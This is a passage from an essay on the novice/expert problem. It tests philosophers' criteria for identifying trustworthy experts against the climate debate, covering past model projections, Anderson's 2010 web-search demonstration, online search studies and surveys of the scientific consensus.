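# Can laypeople tell climate scientists from contrarians? A test of criteria for identifying experts

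## The problem of choosing between experts, and why climate science tests it

The novice/expert problem is how someone without expertise in a subject can rationally decide which experts to believe when they disagree. Patients face it when two doctors recommend different treatments, and jurors face it when each side in a trial brings its own expert. The problem is at least as old as Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man who knows no medicine could tell a real doctor from a pretender.

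Laypeople can judge a scientific claim on its evidence (first-order assessment) or judge the trustworthiness of the people who make it (second-order assessment). In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) explains that most of his colleagues have given up on first-order assessment by laypeople because anyone who could settle what the experts dispute would already have much of their expertise. Second-order assessment is difficult because laypeople mostly see reputations, which don't always match expertise. As Grundmann points out in *Experts*, charlatans are reputed to be experts without being competent, and some geniuses go unrecognized.

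### Hardwig's challenge and Goldman's five sources

The modern debate starts with the philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). Hardwig noticed that he believed many things, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, without having the evidence for them. He thought such beliefs could still be rational, and concluded that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". A layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, even if the layperson could never follow the expert's reasoning. Hardwig counted the layperson's reasons as evidence about the expert, but not as evidence for the claim itself.

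Deferring to experts works while they agree. When they disagree, Hardwig granted, a layperson has no method for deciding between them and must either suspend belief or choose one "on some admittedly nonrational basis". He allowed two exceptions. Someone able to rank the experts could defer to the best of them, and any layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who is biased or lying. Hardwig thought that such personal objections matter more coming from laypeople than from fellow experts, who can test the argument. To rank experts, he suggested asking other experts, as a patient might ask several physicians about the local cardiologists. He admitted that this only extends the layperson's reliance on experts, and that even the best experts will sometimes disagree. In a later paper, from 1991, he called lay trust "blind".

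The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, took that word as a form of skepticism and tried to answer it. He listed five sources of evidence that a novice might use to prefer one expert to a rival:

- Argumentative performance: one expert keeps answering the other's objections, while the other leaves objections unanswered.
- Agreement of other experts: more of the people who know the subject side with one rival.
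- Appraisal by meta-experts: people qualified to judge competence rate one rival higher, whether directly or through degrees and accreditations.
- Interests and biases: one rival stands to gain from a particular answer.
- Track record: one rival has more often been right before.

Goldman called most of what experts say to each other esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot check it. The novice therefore has to infer expertise from the way the argument goes, and Goldman acknowledged that polished speakers can fake this. Levy goes further and expects a well-prepared debater to outshine an expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater.

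Agreement is harder to fake, but its weight depends on independence, the degree to which the experts who agree reached their views separately. Goldman showed this with a short calculation. Let H be the disputed claim, and let X and Y be two experts who believe it. Their joint belief supports H in proportion to how much likelier it would be if H were true than if H were false. That ratio breaks into two parts:

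[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)]

If Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right, Y's agreement multiplies the odds on H by one and so adds no evidence. Suppose each expert accepts true claims of this sort 80 percent of the time and false ones 20 percent of the time. One expert's belief then multiplies the odds on H by four, and a second expert who reached the same view separately raises the factor to 16. Adding any number of disciples who simply follow the first expert leaves it at four. Y's agreement can still count after Y has heard X's reasons, provided that Y looked for flaws in them and would have dissented on finding one.

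An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out about. Goldman cited a comparison of published cancer-drug studies in which 38 percent of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. He worried more about bias across a whole field. If researchers competing for money habitually overstated their findings to outsiders, the agreement of colleagues and the credentials they confer would reflect the same bias. Novices would struggle to detect it, or to judge an outsider's accusation of it. Contrarians make this accusation against climate science.

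Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence. A layperson can't now check an astronomer's forecast of an eclipse on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone in the right town can see whether it happens. A person who keeps making such forecasts and keeps being right must know something, and the novice can learn this without learning any astronomy. But novices seldom have the track records of the particular experts they are judging.

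Levy accepts that all five sources bear on reliability but denies that novices can use them to settle a real dispute. His main example is independence. Scientists rely on coauthors, other laboratories and neighboring fields all the time, and only a specialist can tell when they rely on them too much. So when a contrarian concedes that there is a consensus but calls it groupthink, a layperson can't judge whether the charge is true. Levy thinks the criteria help people who already trust the right sources extend that trust to others, but do little for people who trust the wrong sources or don't know whom to trust. This is partly a claim about what happens when ordinary people try to use the criteria, which can be tested on a dispute with a known answer.

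### What climate scientists assert and contrarians deny

Climate scientists hold that the planet is warming and that people are the cause. In *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) put the average surface temperature for 2016–2025 at 1.26 °C above that of 1850–1900. They estimated that human activity caused 1.24 °C of this, with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 1.5 °C. Human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025 and was growing by about 0.27 °C per decade. They attributed this pace to record greenhouse gas emissions and a decline in the air pollution that had masked some of the warming.

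Here, a contrarian is someone who publicly rejects central findings of climate science while claiming relevant authority. In *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021) sorted contrarian claims into five categories: the warming is not happening, humans are not causing it, its effects will not be bad, the proposed solutions will not work, and climate science and its advocates are unreliable. Only the last category is about whom to trust, and such claims are common on Twitter. Researchers later applied an expanded version of the paper's classifier to five million climate tweets from six months of 2022. More than half of the contrarian claims they found attacked scientists, activists or other climate actors, according to *New paper about detecting climate misinformation on Twitter/X*, a post on Skeptical Science, a website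 that rebuts contrarian arguments.

Some of that quarrel is the work of organized doubt campaigns, which are funded, coordinated efforts to make a scientific finding look more disputed than it is. American cigarette companies supplied the model. In 1954, after studies tied smoking to lung cancer, they jointly set up a research committee and announced it in newspaper advertisements across the country. For decades afterward they paid for research and publicity meant to persuade the public that the question was still open. "Doubt is our product," an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969. The companies did not have to win the scientific argument, since a smoker who thinks the experts are divided has a reason to put off quitting, and a legislator has a reason to wait. Opponents of climate policy later used the same approach. It exploits Hardwig's advice that laypeople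 suspend belief when experts are divided, because suspended belief is all the sponsors need.

### Checking the answer without the criteria

A test of criteria for choosing experts needs independent evidence of which experts are right. If credentials and agreement were the only grounds for thinking climate scientists right, finding that these criteria favor them would prove nothing. Past predictions can provide independent evidence because they can be checked against measured temperatures. They are on Goldman's list of criteria, but checking them does not presuppose any of the criteria that the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed for citizens in 2011, which rest on credentials, honesty, responsiveness to other inquirers and consensus.

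In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections of global surface temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with observations. Each comparison ran from the projection's publication to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. Ten of the 17 were consistent, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

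A projection can miss because the physics is wrong or because the modelers guessed wrong about future emissions, which depend on economies and governments. To separate these causes, Hausfather and colleagues also compared warming per unit of forcing. Forcing is the push that greenhouse gases and other influences give to the planet's energy balance. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections passed. They also gave each projection a skill score, where one means perfect agreement and zero means no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 by either measure.

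The best-known case is the projection that the NASA scientist James Hansen published in 1988, the year he testified to the US Senate about global warming. The scenario he thought most plausible overstated the warming through 2017 by about 54 percent. Much of the error arose because he expected higher emissions of methane and halocarbons than occurred. The amount his model warmed for a given forcing was consistent with observations. The gap looks smaller over a longer period. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, a page that working climate scientists maintain, gave the observed trend since 1984 as 0.23 °C per decade in its January 2026 update, against 0.29 °C in the same scenario. Hansen's high and low scenarios projected 0.35 and 0.15 °C per decade.

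The uncorrected results were already good, and correcting the forecasts after the event, which a suspicious reader might object to, left the average skill unchanged. Some projections were too high and others too low. The early projections are the strongest evidence, because in the 1970s scientists had little observed warming to extrapolate from and thought the world had been cooling for some decades. One of the four authors, Gavin Schmidt, works at the NASA institute that produced Hansen's model, but the team used five different temperature records and put its code and data online.

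This check is still less clear-cut than checking the prediction of an eclipse. Laypeople can't observe the global mean temperature directly, so they have to trust the people who compile the records. Those records reflect both weather and climate, as IntelliNews noted in *The world is on track to warm 25% more*. El Niño and La Niña raise and lower the temperature for reasons that have little to do with greenhouse gases. Using periods of several decades reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.

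Contrarians also compare models with observations. Roy Spencer, a meteorologist who helped write a contrarian report for the US Energy Department, describes an "epic climate model failure" in his blog post *Tropical Tropospheric Temperature Trends, 1979-2025*. He finds that the models overstate the warming of the air several kilometers above the tropics. The complaint that models can run hot has some merit even at the surface. In Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, Zeke Hausfather himself calculated in December 2025 that the average of the newest generation of models had warmed about 25 percent faster than the world since 1970, because a subset of them was too sensitive to carbon dioxide. The previous two generations had tracked the warming closely over that period. Which of these comparisons matters most is a first-order question about the climate, so a novice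 who sees both Spencer's and Hausfather's is partly back in the position Hardwig described.

The forecasts show that the surface has warmed roughly as much as the physics of greenhouse gases led scientists to expect. This refutes the claim that the warming is not happening and makes it very hard to maintain that greenhouse gases have little to do with it. The forecasts do not settle how sensitive the climate is to a doubling of carbon dioxide, how bad the effects will be or what governments should do, and there are no known answers yet to check experts against on those questions.

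A more serious limit is that the consensus was right on the central question, so climate science cannot test how well the criteria work when a consensus is wrong. The simple rule "side with the majority" would pass the climate test, but it would fail wherever most specialists had made the same mistake. A whole specialty can rest on a mistake. Grundmann's example is the phrenologist Franz Gall, who was never an expert on personality because nobody can read personality from the shape of a skull. Citizens who had to make up their minds in 1988 also could not compare Hansen's projection with the next three decades of temperatures, so they needed some other kind of evidence.

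### Four questions for each case

The climate dispute has produced petitions, surveys, leaked emails and official reports, and each gave the public some evidence about whom to believe. Four questions make it possible to compare them:

- Access: could a layperson have found the evidence, with an ordinary education and a reasonable amount of time?
- Direction: did the evidence favor the side that was in fact right?
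- Imitation: could the other side produce something that looked the same, or obscure the real thing?
- Use: did people rely on the evidence when they made up their minds?

The old projections do well on direction and on access, since RealClimate's charts are now free online. They do less well on imitation, because Spencer's charts are also free and look just as technical to someone who cannot explain why the tropical troposphere should or should not decide the matter. Use has to be measured separately, in surveys and experiments, because people who can judge experts reliably may not be inclined to do so.

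## Anderson's 2010 demonstration that a web search is enough

Anderson (2011) argued in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* that a citizen with a high-school education can find out whom to believe about climate change from the first few results of a Google search. Her main concern was democracy, since governments base many policies on research that most voters cannot assess. If voters decide anyway, the policy may ignore the evidence, and if scientists decide for them, it may lack democratic legitimacy. Anderson proposed second-order assessment, in which citizens judge which scientists to trust. She argued that people rely on one another's testimony all the time, and that citizens who rely on scientists are still doing their job as citizens if they can make this judgment.

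This committed her to a stronger claim than Goldman's, because she needed grounds for trust that almost any voter could find and use. She therefore assumed only that voters had a high-school education, could navigate the web at a basic level, and had no access to scholarly work that wasn't online.

### Criteria for judging a scientist

Anderson wants laypeople to ask whether someone who makes a scientific claim is in a position to know, reports his or her beliefs honestly, and answers to others who know the subject. To settle whether a person is in a position to know, she proposes an expertise ranking, from lowest to highest:

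1. Laypeople.
2. People with a bachelor's degree in science, or a professional degree in an applied science far from the field.
3. Scientists with a PhD in another field.
4. Scientists with a PhD in another field and a relevant skill, such as a statistician judging how the field uses statistics.
5. Scientists with a PhD in the field.
6. Scientists who regularly publish peer-reviewed research in the field.
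7. Scientists whose current work other experts in the field recognize and build on.
8. Leaders of the field, who advanced its accepted theories, opened major lines of research or developed its standard methods.

A person's word should count for more at each level, and the weight rises most steeply over the top three, so most of the difference is between people who do research in the field and people who only trained in it. On a subject as technical as climate science, Anderson rates levels two and three as low expertise, so the word of a physicist famous for work in another specialty counts for little. Laypeople can identify the upper levels by looking up citation counts, grants, prizes and membership of bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences. The ranking covers only technical questions. Anderson holds that laypeople often have relevant knowledge of their own, and that scientists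 have no special authority over the value judgments in applied science.

Some contrarians have published in the field and would rank fairly high, so Anderson also looks at conduct. She lists four signs of dishonesty:

- Conflicts of interest, such as money from someone with a stake in the claim.
- Earlier scientific dishonesty, such as plagiarism, faked data or repeatedly citing research that does not support the claim.
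- Misleading statements, such as cherry-picked data or quotations taken out of context.
- Persistently misrepresenting opponents, or falsely accusing them of dishonesty.

Some of these signs are easier to read than others. Laypeople can often look up who funds a scientist. But to spot cherry-picked data, they would have to know which data are missing, and to recognize an accusation as false, they would have to know that the accused was honest. Anderson concedes that some dishonesty is hard for laypeople to assess. She relies on cases in which someone has already posted proof online that can be checked without special knowledge.

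Epistemic responsibility, in Anderson's sense, means answering to the community of inquirers for one's claims. She calls people dogmatic if they keep making a claim while ignoring the counterevidence of relevant experts, and arrogant if they also expect the public to take their word for it. She again lists four warning signs:

- Evading peer review, for example by withholding data or methods without good reason, by not submitting work to journals, or by taking it to the press or to politicians first.
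- Dialogic irrationality, which is repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation.
- Promoting crackpot theories on other subjects, such as the theory that HIV does not cause AIDS.
- Choosing to associate with crackpots, by publishing their work or publishing in their venues.

Anderson counts a theory as crackpot only if the general public knows it is baseless. She leaves out homeopathy, for instance, because she does not expect laypeople to recognize it as baseless.

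### What a layperson can see in an argument about whales

Anderson illustrates dialogic irrationality with an imaginary argument about evolution. A man who rejects evolution says there are no transitional fossils between species. A paleontologist cites whales as a counterexample. A line of fossils runs from *Sinonyx*, a four-legged hoofed animal, through *Pakicetus*, *Ambulocetus*, *Rodhocetus*, *Basilosaurus* and *Dorudon* to the modern toothed whales. The hind limbs gradually disappear, and the nostrils move from the front of the head to the top, where they form a blowhole. The man then repeats that there are no transitional fossils.

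A layperson listening to this probably can't tell *Pakicetus* from *Rodhocetus*. But the paleontologist has named several examples of something that supposedly doesn't exist, so an answer would have to explain why they don't count, for example because the fossils are forged or in the wrong order. The man gives no such explanation, and he could have said the same thing if the paleontologist had kept quiet. The layperson can notice this without knowing whether the paleontologist is right about the fossils.

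Anderson then imagines that the man had instead said that *Ambulocetus* and *Rodhocetus* can't be transitional because they are reptiles. They were mammals, so he would be wrong, but his reply would have the form of an answer. Anderson accepts that a layperson could not then accuse him of dialogic irrationality. Anyone willing to make up a reason will therefore pass the test, and the layperson is left with a dispute about the anatomy of fossils. So although failing the test is good evidence against someone, passing it is very weak evidence in their favor.

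The layperson also has to see the whole exchange. In public disputes the claim, the refutation and the repetition often appear in different places and years apart, and a listener who hears only the repetition can't know that the claim has already been refuted. Anderson restricts the criterion to cases in which laypeople can verify that the two sides have engaged with each other. She adds that scientists need not reply to every alternative theory, because some theories may never come to their attention. That is reasonable, but it allows contrarians whom scientists have ignored to say that the scientists are the ones leaving objections unanswered.

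### Consensus, and what to do without one

Anderson's main advice is to follow a consensus of trustworthy experts, so the criteria for individuals partly help decide whose agreement counts. To find out whether a consensus exists, laypeople can consult reviews of the peer-reviewed literature, surveys of experts, and statements by leaders of the field, such as reports from the National Academy of Sciences. With surveys, they can check whether the questions were slanted, whether only real experts took part and whether the sample was representative.

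Anderson trusts a consensus because of the variety of people who share it. Scientists come to a question from different fields, with different evidence and methods, and they check one another's biases. If the vast majority still converge on an answer, a bias that affects only some of them is unlikely to be the cause. Variety has the same role in her argument as independence has in Goldman's calculation, but none of her three kinds of evidence measures variety directly. A survey can show that nearly all specialists agree, but not how many of them reached the view separately, so it doesn't rule out groupthink.

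Anderson tells laypeople to accept a consensus once there is one, despite a handful of dissenters or a few cases of error or dishonesty among those who share it. Until then, they should suspend judgment. The bioethicist Jamie Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, applies this last advice to a disagreement over COVID-19 vaccines for children aged 12 to 15. Britain's vaccine advisory committee recommended against them because of uncertainty about their safety, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended them. Watson thinks that the two recommendations cancel each other out, and that laypeople should not believe either body until expert opinion settles. But parents still had to decide whether to vaccinate their children, and suspending judgment gave them no basis for deciding.

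Watson adds that only genuine experts can cancel out other experts. If two health agencies disagree, for example, anti-vaccine activists should not break the tie. Anderson's ranking has a similar consequence for organized doubt campaigns. A sponsor who recruits dissenters from levels two and three has not divided the experts, so a citizen who checks the dissenters' levels has no reason to suspend judgment, though the campaign can still work on people who don't check.

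### The search of April 2010

Anderson tried out her criteria on the web in April 2010. She counted information as readily accessible if it appeared in the first few results of a simple Google search, or through a prominent link from one of them. She thought it would be too much to expect the public to search further.

Anderson searched for "global warming", and the first result other than news stories was Wikipedia's article. She considered this a reasonable place to start because Wikipedia's editors correct one another, try to keep the entries politically neutral and have to cite published work. The article's section on debate and skepticism was too brief to help, but it opened with links to longer articles on scientific opinion, climate change denial and the global warming controversy.

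In the article on scientific opinion, Anderson found all three kinds of evidence for a consensus. She read that in 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had put the chance that humans caused most of the warming at 90 percent or more. She also read that surveys of papers and of scientists reported overwhelming agreement, that 32 national science academies endorsed the theory of human-caused warming, and that no scientific body of national or international standing rejected it.

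Next she looked up the dissenters. One link led to the Oregon Petition, most of whose signers had no degree in a relevant science. Another led to a report by minority staff of a US Senate committee, which purported to list more than 700 scientists who rejected the theory. Wikipedia's editors had also linked to Greenfyre, a blog whose author had checked the names and found that many were not scientists. Many others accepted the theory and had protested in vain about being listed. Some had oil-industry funding, and some were creationists. The blog post's title mentions 400 names, so it seems to cover an earlier, shorter version of the list. Wikipedia's own list of dissenting scientists was open to anyone with one peer-reviewed article in any science, and most people on it had never published their dissent in a peer-reviewed journal.

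Anderson then compared how the two sides handled criticism. She found that mainstream scientists investigated alleged errors and dropped the findings that didn't hold up, while contrarians kept repeating claims that others had refuted. Her main example was the dispute over the "hockey stick" graph of past temperatures. It resembled the whale dialogue, but it took years, and a reader could follow it only because Wikipedia's editors had put the steps in order.

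The third site in Google's results, Globalwarming.org, was contrarian. Its operators disclosed funding from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that promotes business interests and limited government. None of the contributors seemed to have scientific training. Anderson concluded that the site lacked expertise and that its funding was a reason to doubt it.

Anderson concluded that a consensus of trustworthy experts existed, and that the dissenters had either not submitted their views for peer review or not got them past it. She considered the rival explanation that mainstream scientists were keeping sound dissenting papers out of the journals. If so, she replied, the dissenters would have documented many unfairly rejected papers, with the referees' comments and their own answers. They had not done so. This is a good argument, because the dissenters could easily produce such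 a collection. But nobody could confirm from the first few search results that none existed, so checking this claim takes more effort than Anderson was willing to ask of the public.

### Whether the search is easy for anyone else

In 2010, laypeople could easily find the evidence online, and it supported the correct conclusion. Anderson warned that web pages change, but when she checked them again later, she found no major change in their climate content.

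However, Anderson barely had to use her own criteria. She mostly read what Wikipedia's editors had already found out, and didn't look up citation counts to place anyone on the ranking or check any data for cherry-picking. A citizen who does the same is trusting those editors, and trusting Google to rank their articles first. That may well be wise, but, as Levy would expect, the method will do little for someone who thinks Wikipedia is biased.

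The Senate report shows how imitating the outward signs of expertise can make it harder to identify experts. A reader judging by those signs would surely prefer a Senate committee's report to a blog. To see that the blogger was right, the reader would have to look up some of the names, which is possible with a high-school education but takes more than a few clicks.

Anderson was also a professor of philosophy who knew what she was looking for. She showed that the information was there but didn't test whether other people could find it. Breakstone, Smith and colleagues (2021) ran something close to that test in *Students' Civic Online Reasoning*. They gave 3,446 American high-school students a live internet connection and six tasks, one of which was to investigate a website that claimed to "disseminate factual reports" on climate science. The News Literacy Project identified the site as co2science.org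 in *Study*, its account of the research. Fossil fuel companies had funded the group behind the site, and 96 percent of the students never found this out. Many relied on a site's look, web address, About page or sheer amount of information. Graders gave fewer than 2 percent of the answers the top rating.

This result, which concerns climate, counts heavily against the claim that laypeople can easily spot a conflict of interest. It counts less against the rest of Anderson's route. The students were younger than her imagined citizen, who has finished high school. They also started from a contrarian site, whereas her citizen starts from a neutral search and reaches Wikipedia first. The operators of Globalwarming.org disclosed their funder on the site, so Anderson didn't have to look elsewhere. Better teaching might help. In *The Public Understanding of What?*, the philosopher Arnon Keren argues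 that schools should train students to be "competent outsiders" to science instead of trying to bring their understanding closer to that of scientists.

Searching can even make people's beliefs less accurate. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues asked Americans to judge popular news articles, some of them false, and encouraged some participants to search online first. In the first experiment, searching made people 19 percent more likely to rate a false article as true, an increase of 5.7 percentage points. In the second, people judged an article, searched and then judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6 percent switched to calling it true, while only 5.8 percent of those who had called it true switched to calling it false. Three more experiments found that searching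 raised belief in false articles.

In the last experiment, Aslett and colleagues used a browser extension to record what Google returned. Searching was associated with greater belief in false articles among people who saw a substantial share of unreliable sites, but not among people who saw only very reliable ones. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches for that full phrase, 63 percent brought up an unreliable site, while none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did. Aslett and colleagues call this a data void. Few reliable writers use the phrase, so unreliable ones fill the results. People chose their own search terms, so the comparison between good and bad results was not randomized, but the pattern fits that explanation.

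In 2010, "global warming" was far from a data void. After Wikipedia, most of the results Anderson found were scientific sites, so her search was among those that did no harm. The danger is greater for someone who has just read a contrarian article and searches for a phrase from it.

An earlier experiment in Japan found that searching did reduce false belief. Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021), in *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, tested a widely believed falsehood, that Korean residents make up more than 20 percent of the country's welfare recipients. The true figure is about 1.7 percent. One group spent five to ten minutes searching for whether the claim was true, while another searched for something unrelated. Afterward, 26 percent of the first group believed the claim, compared with 38 percent of the second. Searching helped most among people who disliked South Korea and were therefore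 more inclined to believe the claim. The share of them who believed it fell from about 50 to 26 percent.

About half of the people Kobayashi and colleagues assigned to the two groups dropped out, and those who stayed had to search for at least five minutes, longer than many people would choose to. Still, the contrast with the American results gives Anderson's case some support. The Japanese participants were checking a long-standing claim about a number the government publishes, and the climate consensus is more like that than like a day-old news story.

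### Searching outside Wikipedia

Many people get their scientific information from sources that nobody vets. In *Trusting Scientific Experts in an Online World*, the philosopher Kenneth Boyd looks at blogs, personal websites and social media, where experts and non-experts post side by side. He explicitly leaves out Wikipedia and online journals, so his argument does little to undermine Anderson's own method. It does apply to climate, because contrarians are active on the kinds of sites he describes.

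Boyd points out that people online encounter misinformation about who is trustworthy as well as about the science. He cites a study of Facebook in which climate change deniers linked to networks of blogs that cited one another. These links made the deniers' claims look well supported, filled search results with misleading pages and made non-experts look like experts. Anderson asks laypeople to treat citations by other experts as a mark of level seven, and a reader who can't tell a scientific journal from a blog may mistake these links for such citations.

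People online also lack the tone of voice and facial expressions they use to judge others in person, so Boyd thinks they look for signs that are hard to manipulate. He suggests two. One is endorsement, such as likes, upvotes and followers, which seems hard to fake because it combines the reactions of many people. The other is cooperation, by which he means an expert addressing the reasons and doubts readers already have. Boyd admits that neither is reliable by itself. He says people must endorse a post because they think it is true, and the expert must want readers to believe the truth. He advises scientists to be popular and cooperative.

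The advice to be popular may help scientists reach people, but popularity is poor evidence of expertise. Likes from followers who would like a post whether or not it was true are no better evidence than the agreement of Goldman's disciples. Contrarians can collect likes too, and a reader can't easily tell which endorsements are genuine in Boyd's sense.

Cooperation also raises a difficulty for Anderson, who treats the report of a consensus as the best evidence a layperson can get. Boyd thinks such a report suits people who are willing to take an expert's word, but that people who already have reasons for doubt may hear it as a refusal to discuss those reasons. If Boyd is right, telling doubters that 97 percent of scientists agree could lower their trust, and the strongest evidence in Anderson's search would be least useful to the people who need it most.

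### Questions without a visible consensus

The philosopher Michael Fuerstein heard an early version of Anderson's paper at a conference in Greifswald, Germany, in May 2010, and objected that not all science is as clear-cut as global warming. He gave the example of supply-side economics, where someone who searches the web to find out whether tax cuts pay for themselves will find a mass of confusing terminology and no clear report of a consensus.

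Anderson replied that economists do have a consensus that tax cuts do not stimulate enough growth to pay for themselves at the tax rates then in force in the United States. She blamed the confusion on a "democratic deficit", in that knowledgeable citizens ought to provide sources that laypeople can find and understand, but had not done so on this subject.

Her reply doesn't affect the climate case, but it weakens the general claim. A citizen who followed her rules in 2010 would have found no consensus about tax cuts and suspended judgment, although by her own account there was a consensus to accept. Someone relying on a web search can't distinguish a consensus that nobody has written up from a lack of consensus. Laypeople can therefore judge experts only where someone has already gathered the evidence for them, as Wikipedia's editors had done for climate.

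Fuerstein also objected that many citizens don't care about the truth and spread falsehoods that serve their interests. This objection applies to climate, but it concerns whether people are inclined to use the criteria rather than whether they can. Anderson didn't think most citizens would behave this way under fully democratic conditions. She had already conceded that many Americans were not inclined to use the criteria, partly because of misleading news coverage and cultural cognition.

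*Second-Order Assessment of Scientific Expert Claims and Sharing Epistemic Burdens* (2022), by George Kwasi Barimah, describes a harder case from Ghana. After the 2014 Ebola outbreak in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, researchers planned to test two vaccines in Ghana, which had no cases. Ghana's Food and Drugs Authority approved the trials and vouched for their safety. The Ghana Academy of Arts and Sciences, a body of eminent professors, objected that one of the trials was unsafe, that Ghana was not ready for it and that it would include children. Newspapers accused the authority of not informing the public, and a rumor spread that the trials were meant to bring Ebola into the country. Parliament suspended the trials and approved them five months later, but by then they had lost momentum, and they never took place.

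Barimah asks how Anderson's criteria would have helped Ghanaians. Her ranking applies to individual scientists, but the statements here came from two institutions, so the public couldn't see whose judgment either statement reflected. He thinks the authority deserved more trust because regulating trials is its job, but he grants that having a mission doesn't guarantee carrying it out well. Little of the relevant information was online. Most Ghanaians got their news from radio and television, and in many of the rural areas where such trials often take place, most people had not finished high school.

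The Ghana case is even more awkward for Anderson than Barimah suggests. She treats election to an honorary academy as a mark of the highest level of expertise, and a national academy's reports as evidence of consensus, but in Ghana the national academy was the body that objected. She would presumably have advised suspending judgment, which was not a neutral choice for a parliament that had to allow or stop the trials. There is also no known answer to check the criteria against, and the dispute was partly about whether to expose children to risk, a question on which Anderson gives scientists no special authority.

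Some of Barimah's objections are more general. He doubts that high school prepares anyone to detect plagiarism or faked data, or to find and read reviews of the scientific literature. He also asks how many experts have to agree before there is a consensus. These objections don't matter much for climate, because other people had found and summarized the reviews, and agreement was so nearly complete that the exact threshold made no difference. They would matter a great deal in a new emergency, when there may be no Wikipedia article to read.

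Barimah thinks experts should do most of the work, because they know the field. When they address the public, they should state their qualifications and track record, say whether their colleagues agree, and tell laypeople where to check. Laypeople could then confirm a degree with the university that awarded it, or look up the journal that published a study. Barimah recognizes that a dishonest expert would be supplying the evidence of his or her own honesty, so he wants science journalists to check qualifications and conflicts of interest before they report a claim.

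This would make the criteria much easier to use, and it would have helped the Ghanaian public find out who was behind each statement. It would help less against organized doubt campaigns, whose experts can also supply lists of degrees and publications and assure people that the field is divided. A lot then depends on journalists, who by Barimah's own account had sensationalized the story in Ghana.

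## Counting the consensus: surveys of papers and scientists

A citizen who followed Anderson's route would learn of the climate consensus secondhand, from Wikipedia's summaries of studies that tried to measure it. Some researchers read published papers, while others questioned scientists or looked at what they had signed. Most of their estimates are above 90 percent. But they measured agreement with different statements, some weak enough for a contrarian to accept, so anyone using the percentages needs to know which statement each one refers to.

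### Reading the papers

The historian of science Naomi Oreskes published the first well-known count in 2004. She sorted the abstracts of 928 journal papers from 1993 to 2003 by their position on the 2001 conclusion of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that most of the warming of the previous 50 years was likely due to the increase in greenhouse gases. Of the papers, 75 percent accepted this conclusion explicitly or implicitly, 25 percent dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position, and none rejected it.

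Oreskes counted papers about the effects of climate change, or about ways to limit it, as implicitly accepting human-caused warming. Another team later applied a stricter rule to nearly the same papers and found that only 28 percent endorsed human-caused warming, 72 percent took no position, and none rejected it. The absence of rejections therefore depends less on the classification rule than Oreskes's figure of 75 percent acceptance does.

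The social anthropologist Benny Peiser tried to repeat Oreskes's count and produced 34 abstracts that he thought rejected or doubted the consensus. Her paper had made checking harder by giving her search term as "climate change" when she had searched for "global climate change", an error corrected in Science's *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005). The computer scientist Peter Norvig found obvious errors in Peiser's count and thought the journal was right to reject it. Norvig also read 25 abstracts and found that 20 percent explicitly endorsed the consensus, whereas Peiser had reported 1 percent. According to Skeptical Science, Peiser eventually retracted his criticism, but the website is not neutral, since its founder, John Cook, led the next big count.

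Cook's team produced the famous figure of 97 percent in 2013, in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*. Volunteers rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 without seeing author or journal names. Of these abstracts, 66.4 percent took no position on human-caused warming, 32.6 percent endorsed it, 0.7 percent rejected it and 0.3 percent were uncertain. Among the third of abstracts that took a position, 97.1 percent endorsed human-caused warming. People who quote the figure often leave out that it covers only those abstracts.

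The volunteers used three levels of endorsement. Only the highest required an abstract to state that humans were the main cause of recent warming. An abstract also counted if it stated that humans were causing warming without saying how much, or only implied that they were. The 97 percent therefore measures agreement that humans are causing global warming, which is a weaker claim than the statement Oreskes used.

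Some abstracts took no clear position, so Cook's team emailed 8,547 authors and asked them to rate their own papers based on the full text. About 14 percent replied, and they rated 2,142 papers. They rated 35.5 percent as taking no position and 97.2 percent of the rest as endorsing the consensus. They also rated as endorsements more than half of the papers whose abstracts had seemed neutral.

The economist Richard Tol was Cook's most persistent critic. In *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016), he complained that many abstracts were unaccounted for and that Cook's team had not tested for systematic differences between raters. He also said the team had not explained how it kept raters from influencing one another or looking up extra information. These are fair questions, because all the raters accepted the consensus, 12 of them did 97 percent of the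 work, and pairs of raters initially disagreed about the level of endorsement in a third of cases.

The authors' ratings of their own papers are a partial check on whether the volunteers favored the consensus. For the same 2,142 papers, the volunteers counted 791 endorsements and 12 rejections, while the authors counted 1,342 and 39. The volunteers missed many endorsements, but an even larger share of the rejections. Among the papers each group classed as endorsing or rejecting, agreement was 98.5 percent by the volunteers' ratings and 97.2 percent by the authors'. This suggests that the volunteers leaned toward the consensus, but only by about one percentage point. The low response rate leaves some doubt, since nobody knows whether dissenters were more or less likely than others to reply.

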